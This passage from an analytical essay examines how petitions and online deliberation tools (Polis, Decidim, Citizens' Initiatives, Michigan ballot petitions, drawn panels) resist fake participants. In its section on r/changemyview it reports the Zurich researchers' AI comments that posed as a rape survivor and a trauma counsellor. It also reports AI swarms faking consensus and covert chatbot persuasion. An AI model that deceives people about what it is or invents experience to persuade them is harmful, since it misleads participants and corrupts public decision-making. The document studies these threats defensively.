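Organisers told the Commission that people were reluctant to hand over personal data, and the campaigners at citizens-initiative.eu celebrated when France stopped asking for identity numbers. The certified totals for the videogames initiative allow a rough test of whether asking for a number reduces signatures. The nine countries that do not ask for one have about 204 million people and produced 3.1 signatures per 1,000, while the 18 that do have about 246 million and produced 2.7. Wealth or interest in games could explain this small gap. Sweden and Estonia, which both ask for a number, each had nearly 7 per 1,000.

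Finland had the most, almost 10 per 1,000, and asked for only an address and date of birth. But its national petitions have much stricter identity checks. Since 2012, Finnish citizens have been able to send a proposal to their parliament by collecting 50,000 signatures in six months. To sign online, they log in with their bank, a mobile certificate or a chip card. Relative to population, the threshold is about six times as high as Britain's 100,000, yet dozens of initiatives have reached it. The one for same-sex marriage passed 50,000 on its first day in 2013 and finished with 166,851, about 3% of the population.

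A petition can succeed even if signers must prove their identity. In Finland, it helps that most people already use a bank login, so they don't have to set up anything new. When the login is optional, few people choose it. By late 2023, the Commission's system accepted national electronic identities from 16 countries, but only 5% of that year's signatures were made with them. Finland joined later, as the twenty-first country.

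Looking only at successful petitions also leaves out those that failed because signing was a nuisance. Britain's largest petition, in 2019, had 6.1 million signatures, equal to 9% of the population and three times the Finnish share. The difference may come partly from the easier form, partly from the subject (cancelling Brexit) and partly from fake signatures.

### South Korea's two petition sites

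In August 2017, the office of South Korean President Moon Jae-in opened a petition site and promised to answer any petition that gained 200,000 signatures in 30 days. People logged in with a social media account, so someone with accounts on several services could sign several times. In February 2018, the office disabled login through the messaging app KakaoTalk after reports that people were using it to sign repeatedly.

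In 2019, a petition to dissolve South Korea's main conservative party passed 1.8 million signatures. A conservative politician pointed to a surge of visitors from Vietnam, and the president's office replied that nearly all visitors on the busiest day were in Korea. Neither figure showed how many different people had signed, and the signature count didn't either, because people signed using social media logins and one person can have several accounts.

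The site closed when Moon left office in May 2022. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, had opened its own petition site in January 2020. A petition's author first needs 100 endorsers, who verify their identities the same way later signers do. Most use a mobile phone. This is stricter than typing in a code, because the phone company matches the person's name and birth date to its customer records. A petition that then gains 50,000 signatures in 30 days goes to a committee.

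In summer 2024, a petition to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol collected over 1.4 million signatures in a month, almost 3% of the population, despite the site's stricter login. The record on the presidential site was about 2.7 million. As in the comparison between Finland and Britain, the site with the easier login had the larger record.

### Circulators who swear for strangers

American ballot petitions mostly use paper and a kind of paid vouching. Campaigns hire circulators to collect signatures and sign a certificate about them on every sheet. Unlike a Minnesota voter who vouches for a neighbour, a circulator needn't know the signers and can vouch for thousands of them. Many campaigns pay circulators by the signature.

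In spring 2022, Michigan election staff found 36 circulators whose sheets contained no valid signatures. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Staff Report on Fraudulent Nominating Petitions* (2022) estimates that they submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures across ten petition drives, or nearly 1,900 per circulator. The sheets showed signs of forgery. Many had no folds, scuffs or rain marks, and almost all were full, which is rare because people from different counties need different sheets. Some had the same handwriting on every line. Others looked "round-tabled", meaning that several people had passed them around and each forged one line.

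Staff then compared signatures with the state's voter file, which holds a sample of each voter's signature. They found misspelled names and signatures for voters who had died or moved away years earlier, and concluded that the forgers had used an old mailing list. Each sheet named its circulator, much as an invitation tree records who invited each member. Once staff distrusted a circulator, they could pull everything that person had submitted to any campaign. They put sheets back if they found genuine signatures among them.

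Five Republican candidates for governor of Michigan lost their places on the ballot. One of them, Perry Johnson, argued that officials should have compared every suspect signature with the one on file. According to the Star Herald, they had checked only about a fifth of some 7,000. In *Perry Johnson v Board of State Canvassers* (2022), the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against him because the law required officials to investigate but not to compare each signature. The state's Supreme Court refused his appeal two days later. When it also turned down another candidate, one of its justices (2022) wrote that the complaint about unchecked signatures might have some merit.

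The statistics support the officials. Johnson was about 1,200 signatures short, so he would have had enough only if roughly one in six of the suspect ones were genuine. Staff had checked about 1,400 of those and found no genuine ones. They didn't choose them at random, but the rest seem unlikely to have been so different.

Prosecutors accused no candidate of knowing about the forgeries. In February 2026, a jury convicted Shawn Wilmoth and Willie Reed, whose businesses had sold the signatures, and acquitted a third defendant. Defence lawyers had blamed the circulators. Nine campaigns had paid the businesses over $700,000 (Michigan Public, 2026). Wilmoth was sentenced to 4 to 20 years in prison and $376,601 in restitution, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *One Sentenced for Conducting Criminal Enterprise in 2022 Signature Collection Election Fraud* (2026). This penalty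 was far heavier than those faced by the firms behind the net neutrality comments, but it came almost four years after the candidates had lost their chance to get on the ballot.

The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Staff Memo on Petition Sheets Showing Clear Indications of Fraud* (2024) reports that staff found fewer forgeries that year, but that some sheets alternated between forged and genuine signatures, which may mean forgers had adapted. Rejecting every signature from a suspect circulator would have thrown out genuine ones, so staff looked up signatures one by one where they could affect the result.

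### Three signatures short

Michigan's checks can also reject honest people's signatures. In 2026, a campaign to require proof of citizenship from voters submitted 709,841 signatures and needed 446,198 valid ones. Staff checked a random sample of 1,000, of which 629 had to be valid. They counted 692 valid signatures at first, but only 612 after opponents challenged more of the sample.

Staff had rejected 94 signatures because they didn't look enough like those in the voter file. The campaign could not see the file, but it found 23 people who swore before a notary that they had signed. Officials accepted 14 of these statements, refused five as late, and refused the other four because the signatures on them didn't match the file either. That left 626 valid signatures, three too few. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to intervene in *Americans for Citizen Voting-Michigan v Board of State Canvassers*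 (2026).

A sample of 1,000 signatures was too small to settle a result this close. The estimate was about 444,000 valid signatures, with a 95% margin of error of about 21,000, so the petition may well have had enough. However, the opponents said that at least 100 of the sampled signatures were duplicates and that one person had signed 38 times. Michigan could avoid most of this uncertainty by checking a larger sample whenever the result is close.

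The systems reject very different shares of signatures.

| System | What a signer supplies | Who checks | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Name, address, email | The website, and staff if something looks odd | About 2.5% (2016 petition) |
| European Citizens' Initiative | Name, with an identity number or with address and birth date | National authorities, mostly against population registers | 10.6% (videogames) |
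| Finland, online | Bank, mobile or card login | The login, before signing | Blocked at the login |
| South Korea's National Assembly | Phone-based identity check | The phone company, before signing | Blocked at the login |
| Michigan amendment, 2026 | Handwritten signature, name, address | State staff, against the voter file | 37.4% of the sample |

The British site has the least information with which to reject anyone, so its low figure doesn't show that its petitions are clean. Michigan's high figure includes duplicates, people who weren't registered and at least some genuine signers.

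### What 100,000 fake signatures would cost

The table below shows the cost of 100,000 fake signatures, enough to reach Britain's debate threshold with no real signatures, and of 20,000, enough to bring a petition with 80,000 real signatures up to it. The email figures are based on an assumed price of one cent per address. The phone prices come from the Cambridge index, and the $25 for an electronic identity is the median payment in the marketplace that Mehta studied.

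| Check | One fake | 100,000 fakes | 20,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $0.01 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Code sent to a British phone | $0.10 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Code sent to a Japanese phone | $4.93 | $493,000 | $98,600 |
| Electronic identity | $25 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |

Removing fake signatures afterwards does little to protect a petition that checks only email addresses. If officials removed nine out of ten fakes, an attacker who wanted 100,000 to remain would have to submit a million, which would still cost only $10,000.

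An identity check doesn't need to be unbeatable as long as a fake signature costs more than a real one. Circulators in Michigan used to cost $5 to $7 per signature, and reportedly $20 in 2022, when they were in short supply. At $7, a campaign could collect 100,000 genuine signatures for $700,000. Faking them under an electronic identity check would cost over three times as much, so a rational campaign would hire circulators instead. Michigan's forgers made money because they charged the price of real signatures for fakes that cost them very little to make.

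The $25 figure may also be too low for Finland, because a Finn who sells a bank login also gives the buyer access to the bank account. But buyers don't need the login if the account holder will sign the petition for a fee.

Identity checks should be stricter when reaching the signature threshold has greater consequences. Britain's weak check is defensible for a non-binding debate, since an attacker who spends $10,000 gains only a few hours of parliamentary discussion. The same check would be reckless for a petition that secures a place on a ballot. If the EU's planned digital wallets become common, the Commission could ask for stronger proof without making people type in identity numbers.

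### What sponsors add

Sponsor rules do little to stop fakes directly. In Britain, someone with six email addresses could act as a petition's author and all five required supporters. Paying South Korea's 100 required endorsers $25 each would cost $2,500, a small part of the price of 50,000 verified signatures. Sponsors endorse a petition's text but don't vouch for anyone who signs later. Sponsor rules mainly spare staff from reading proposals that nobody else supports.

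Sponsors matter more when they have something to lose. The Commission publishes the names of an initiative's organisers, who face national penalties for false declarations or fraudulent use of data. This discourages organisers from padding their own petition but does nothing to stop outsiders like those Scott feared. Michigan goes further, because candidates lose their place on the ballot if too few signatures are valid, even if somebody else cheated them. That was harsh on the candidates of 2022, but it gives campaigns a reason to contact the people named on their petitions, which public bodies rarely do. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Johnson, who ran for governor again in 2026, said everyone who signed his petition would get a text message asking them to confirm it. This can catch a forger only if the campaign takes the phone number from its own records and not from the circulator.

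## Online deliberation: opinion maps, forums and drawn panels

Officials who find forged signatures on a petition can remove them and count the rest. An online deliberation is harder to repair because participants read and respond to one another's views. If a fake participant has changed somebody's mind or driven them away, deleting its account doesn't undo the effect.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes deliberation platforms as a loop in which they collect ideas, ask participants what they think of them, and show everyone a summary, which prompts new ideas. Fake participants can interfere at every stage by adding statements until people tire of reading, voting so that the summary misrepresents the group, or arguing with people directly.

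### How Polis turns votes into a map

Polis is a free program for gathering opinions from large groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements. Participants see one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on.
2. The software makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills the remaining gaps with the average vote on each statement.
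3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
5. It gives each statement a consensus score, which is high only if every group tends to agree.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether Uber should operate there. The map split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance. The consensus score is meant to find statements like that. For each group, the software estimates agreement as

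(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement, and 80 agree in one group and 70 in the other. The score is 81/102 × 71/102, or about 0.55. The table shows how it changes when more participants arrive, assuming that the original groups stay the same.

| Who joins | Agreement among all voters | Consensus score |
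|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | 0.55 |
| 900 real people in the first group, 80% of whom agree | 79% | 0.56 |
| 100 fakes in the second group, who all disagree | 50% | 0.28 |
| 100 fakes who form a third group and all disagree | 50% | 0.005 |

The score depends on the share of each group that agrees, not on the group's size, so 900 more supporters barely change it. Polis therefore handles a campaign that brings in one side's supporters much better than a petition does. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, even welcomes such arrivals on its page *Gaming Polis*, because organisers may know less about that side than they think.

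But the score also gives every group something close to a veto. This is meant to protect minorities, and a fake minority would get the same protection. At the earlier example's price of $1.30 each, 100 fake participants run by agents would cost $130. If participants needed a personhood credential and the attacker rented each one for $25, the total would rise to $2,630, still cheap for a developer who stands to win $40,000.

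Other systems that look for agreement between opposing sides have a similar problem. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how a coordinated group could fake such agreement in the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest favouring proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree, so their approach would also need protection against fakes.

Removing the fakes afterwards doesn't necessarily restore the original map. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the number of opinion groups in 112 Polis conversations, and the result differed from the software's in 42 of them. Polis builds each version of the map from the previous one and doesn't export the intermediate steps. If the map changes after an organiser deletes suspicious accounts, either the fakes or the recalculation may have caused the difference. Gelauff recommends that organisers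 clean the data and do their own analysis once voting has closed, which is sensible if they can tell which accounts to remove.

### Wearing people out

Most people in a Polis conversation only vote. In the Uber consultation, about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote the statements that everyone else voted on, so a few fake writers could have set much of the agenda.

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) warns that people who keep seeing the same opinion in different words may leave before they reach less common topics. Many similar statements also give their subject more influence over the map, and someone could use this to keep a divisive issue at the centre. A language model can produce hundreds of these variations in minutes, whereas campaigners once had to write them themselves.

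Gelauff distinguishes conversations that participants could finish from open-ended ones, which had a median of 208 statements. In the open-ended ones, the typical participant voted on 27 statements in under four minutes, and about nine in ten participants never came back. If an attacker doubled the number of statements and Polis showed them all equally often, only 13 or 14 of those 27 would be genuine.

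Polis normally shows new statements, and those that people agree with, more often than others. Other things being equal, a statement with ten "agree" votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes, so a few fake participants who vote early could also affect what real people see. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug made Polis choose statements at random, which removed this weakness.

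Organisers can hold back every new statement until they have approved it, as about half of those in Gelauff's study did. Somebody then has to read them all, and the 2023 paper reports that moderators sometimes removed reasonable opinions for challenging how the organiser had framed the question.

### Who gets to vote

The organisers of the Uber consultation invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider range of people. Small and colleagues do not describe any check that each account belonged to a different person. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* explains that, by default, people could vote without logging in but needed a social media account to add a statement. Polis recognises returning voters by a cookie, a small file in their browser, so someone who switches from a phone to a laptop counts as a new participant.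 Organisers who want a stricter check can send single-use links to a list of people they already know.

This makes it hard to say how often anyone has manipulated Polis. Gelauff collected data from 271 conversations and excluded only two over concerns about the integrity of the votes, but fakes who voted plausibly would not have stood out. The Computational Democracy Project says many attempts to game Polis "would be trivial to detect in the underlying data", which is probably true of clumsy attempts. However, the 2023 paper found that a language model could predict how a participant would vote on a new statement and estimate its own accuracy almost perfectly. Such a model can also make up a believable set of votes.

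The evidence of manipulation is better for another platform, which Newcastle upon Tyne, in northern England, used to ask for views on closing five bridges to motor vehicles. Reid (2021), in *Consultation-Rigging Trolls Get Council’s Goat Over Bridge Closures*, reports that the council called in forensic experts, who found 1,894 fake accounts and 7,131 "malicious" comments. That is fewer than four comments per account, so limiting how much each account could post would have made little difference.

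Real people can also overwhelm an open process. In 2020, German researchers ran an open online survey about the risks of the coronavirus. According to *Gekaperte Umfragen*, an article in DUZ, a magazine about universities, the share of respondents who expected their risk of serious illness to fall jumped from about 10% to about 80% within a week. The researchers closed the survey after a Twitter user pointed them to a group that seemed to be organising responses. Nobody showed that the respondents were fake. If they were real, an identity check would have let them all in, and the results would still not have represented the German public.

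Designers of newer tools often leave the problem of fake participants to others. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) assumes that every voter has already proved their identity, which rules out fakes. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) makes the same assumption but tests what happens when up to a quarter of the real participants work together to promote their own arguments.

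### Decidim and Barcelona's register

Decidim is a free platform that Barcelona launched in 2016. Cities use it to collect proposals, hold debates and let residents vote on parts of the budget. Anyone with an email address can open an account, but to support proposals or vote on the budget in Barcelona, people also have to enter an identity document number, date of birth and postcode, which the software compares with the city's register of residents. It won't verify two accounts with the same document. Together, these checks would stop someone from inventing 500 residents to support a proposal.

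The check applies only when somebody wants to be counted, so it doesn't keep fake accounts off the site. Spammers have opened accounts on Decidim sites to put advertising links on profile pages, and the developers have added tools for reporting and blocking them. Spam accounts can't vote where a city requires verification, but they inflate the number of registered users, so a city should report how many verified residents took part, not how many accounts it has.

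Document numbers, birth dates and postcodes aren't secret either. Somebody with a stolen list could verify accounts in other people's names, just as a forger could sign a European Citizens' Initiative in their names. The real residents would find out only if they tried to verify themselves and the software rejected them as duplicates. The city could prevent this by mailing a code to each person's registered address, but residents would have to wait for the letter.

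Participants also lose some privacy, because the city runs both the register and the platform and residents have to trust it not to look up who supported what. People who work in Barcelona but live elsewhere can't vote. The register is still more inclusive than an electoral roll, because Spanish municipalities have to register residents whatever their immigration status.

### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

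On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum's users. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them.

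In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people. But the researchers compared the AI comments with the forum's usual success rate, which includes many hasty replies. The AI also claimed relevant experience it didn't have, posing for example as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of invented experience. In a public consultation, invented experience would do the most damage where officials rely on residents' first-hand accounts.

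Reddit's automatic systems hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks. The other 13 stayed active, and the researchers said no user had suspected them of being AI.

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The researchers argued that telling people would have ruined the study, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be. The moderators answered that people had come to talk to other people and never agreed to be research subjects. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators had the stronger case, especially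 since the study had no comparison group, which limits what anyone could learn from the deception.

Researchers can study the same question without deceiving a public forum. Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) set up a private Mastodon server where ChatGPT-driven accounts, each with its own personality and politics, debated college students. The students failed to identify the bots.

### Swarms and the owners behind them

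*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, warns of much larger operations. It argues that labour costs, crude messages and slow adjustment limited earlier influence campaigns, and that language models remove those limits. A swarm is a group of AI personas that work together, remember earlier conversations and adapt to reactions. According to Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, such a group could join a community and make an opinion look widely shared.

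The article mainly forecasts what swarms could do, and co-author Jonas Kunst says in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that the group is "not predicting outcomes". There are some early cases. Marcus, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, cites 968 X accounts that posed as Americans and that the US Justice Department linked to a Russian, AI-assisted operation in 2024. This shows that governments have used AI personas, but not that the personas changed anyone's mind.

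Fear of fakes can also do harm. Kevin Leyton-Brown, another co-author, expects people to trust unknown voices less, which would help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots campaigns to get noticed. This resembles the distrust of newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. *Transparenz Check Digitale Diskussionsräume*, a report by Germany's media regulators (die medienanstalten), found much more bot activity under controversial posts than under others. But 57% of users thought there were so many bots that they hardly talked to real people any more, while the people the regulators interviewed considered bots a fairly minor problem compared with trolls and organised commenters.

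The article recommends that platforms look for coordinated behaviour and verify accounts more strictly. A public body should be careful about looking for coordination, because real people also coordinate, as when a residents' association asks its members to comment on the same evening.

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could watch, opened in January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. People could also post while pretending to be agents. If every account had voted on a question, the 1.5 million votes would have represented at most about 17,000 people.

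DiResta favours shared spaces where agents must disclose what they are and whom they work for, since keeping them out entirely is nearly impossible. In one group chat she belonged to, a member's agent replied on his behalf and said it was a bot when asked. The moderator removed it and made the chat humans-only. Disclosure rules should work well for agents like that one, whose owner wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but they wouldn't have stopped the Zurich researchers, who knowingly broke such a rule.

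### How far covert persuasion goes

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how persuasive AI is. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about one percentage point.

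Velez and colleagues also tested a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, and it moved opinion by 21 points. The studies are therefore fairly consistent. AI can be very persuasive when somebody argues with it directly, but has little effect when it only makes an occasional remark.

A fake participant in an online deliberation falls somewhere in between. It hides that it is an AI, but argues openly with people who have come to discuss the issue. That is closer to the conversation that moved people by 21 points, so the one-point result shouldn't reassure a city much. But people in a real forum also hear from neighbours and opponents, and neither study measured whether the effect persists when they do. The fakes' arguments may also be good. If an AI points out a real flaw in a rezoning plan, residents who change their minds have learned something, even though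 they should have known that they were hearing from an AI.

### Drawing participants by lot

A public body can avoid most of these problems by choosing the participants itself. It draws names at random from an official register, invites those people, and then picks volunteers to form a panel that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker, because the invitations go only to people on the register. Ford describes such assemblies as representative "by construction".

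Suppose a city of one million invites 10,000 residents, drawn at random from its register, to join a panel on a rezoning. A thousand volunteer, and the city picks 100 of them by lot. If a developer invents 500 residents, none will be invited, because they aren't on the register. If the developer instead recruits 500 real residents before the draw, about five of them will be invited. Even if all five volunteer, they will fill half a seat on average.

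Buying votes after the draw is a greater danger. The developer could offer 51 members up to $784 each and still break even, about ten times the $78.70 that made an attack profitable in the earlier example. The city can make this harder by keeping members' names private until the panel has finished. If the panel meets in person, members also can't send an agent in their place.

Taiwan tried a variant in March 2024, when its digital ministry asked the public how platforms should use AI against false information. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later said that "the Beijing trolls cannot enter this protected conversation". The ministry texted randomly generated mobile numbers, not people on a register, so somebody with many numbers had more chances, but the advantage was small. If 30 million numbers were in use, an attacker with 1,000 of them would have received about seven texts and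 won fewer than two of the 447 seats.

The table compares that panel with two that invited people by post. The Taiwanese figures come from Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024).

| Panel | Invited | Volunteered | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 30,000 households | about 1,750 (6%) | 110 |
| German parliament's panel on food, 2023 | about 19,300 people on local registers | about 2,200 (11%) | 160 |
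| Taiwan, 2024 | 200,000 phone numbers | 1,760 (0.9%) | 447 |

The people who volunteer may differ from those who don't in ways that a city can't correct. It can make sure the panel has enough young people or renters, but not that it includes enough people who distrust the city and throw its letters away. Some panels also don't mirror the population. Tang said the Taiwanese participants matched the population in occupation, among other things, but 12 of their 44 discussion groups consisted of people who worked in the digital field.

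Panels are also expensive. The British assembly met over six weekends and cost about £520,000, or £4,700 per member. The German parliament set aside about €3 million for its panel, nearly €19,000 per member. Taiwan's panel met online for one afternoon, which must have cost far less but gave people much less time to learn about the subject. A small panel also gives only a rough measure of opinion. Even if everyone invited had accepted, a vote among 160 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

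A panel's organiser has a lot of power because it chooses the question, the experts and the reading material. A dishonest organiser could also rig the draw, so outsiders should be able to watch it. Panels also leave out nearly everyone. A nurse who knows that a proposed rezoning would block the ambulance entrance has only a one in 10,000 chance of a seat, so a city that uses a panel still needs an open channel where she can say so.

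Some governments have combined opinion maps with drawn panels. Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran alongside five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants. Officials could use the public's statements as ideas and leave the drawn members to weigh them, so fake Polis participants would have wasted some of the assembly's time but had no vote in it.

In Germany's "Forum against Fakes", a citizens' panel first proposed 28 measures against disinformation, and the organisers then let the whole country rate them online. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *623,000 online votes* reports that more than 200,000 people took part and that most ratings were favourable. Because the vote was open, fake votes could have distorted the ratings, but they could not have changed the panel's recommendations, which were already on record.
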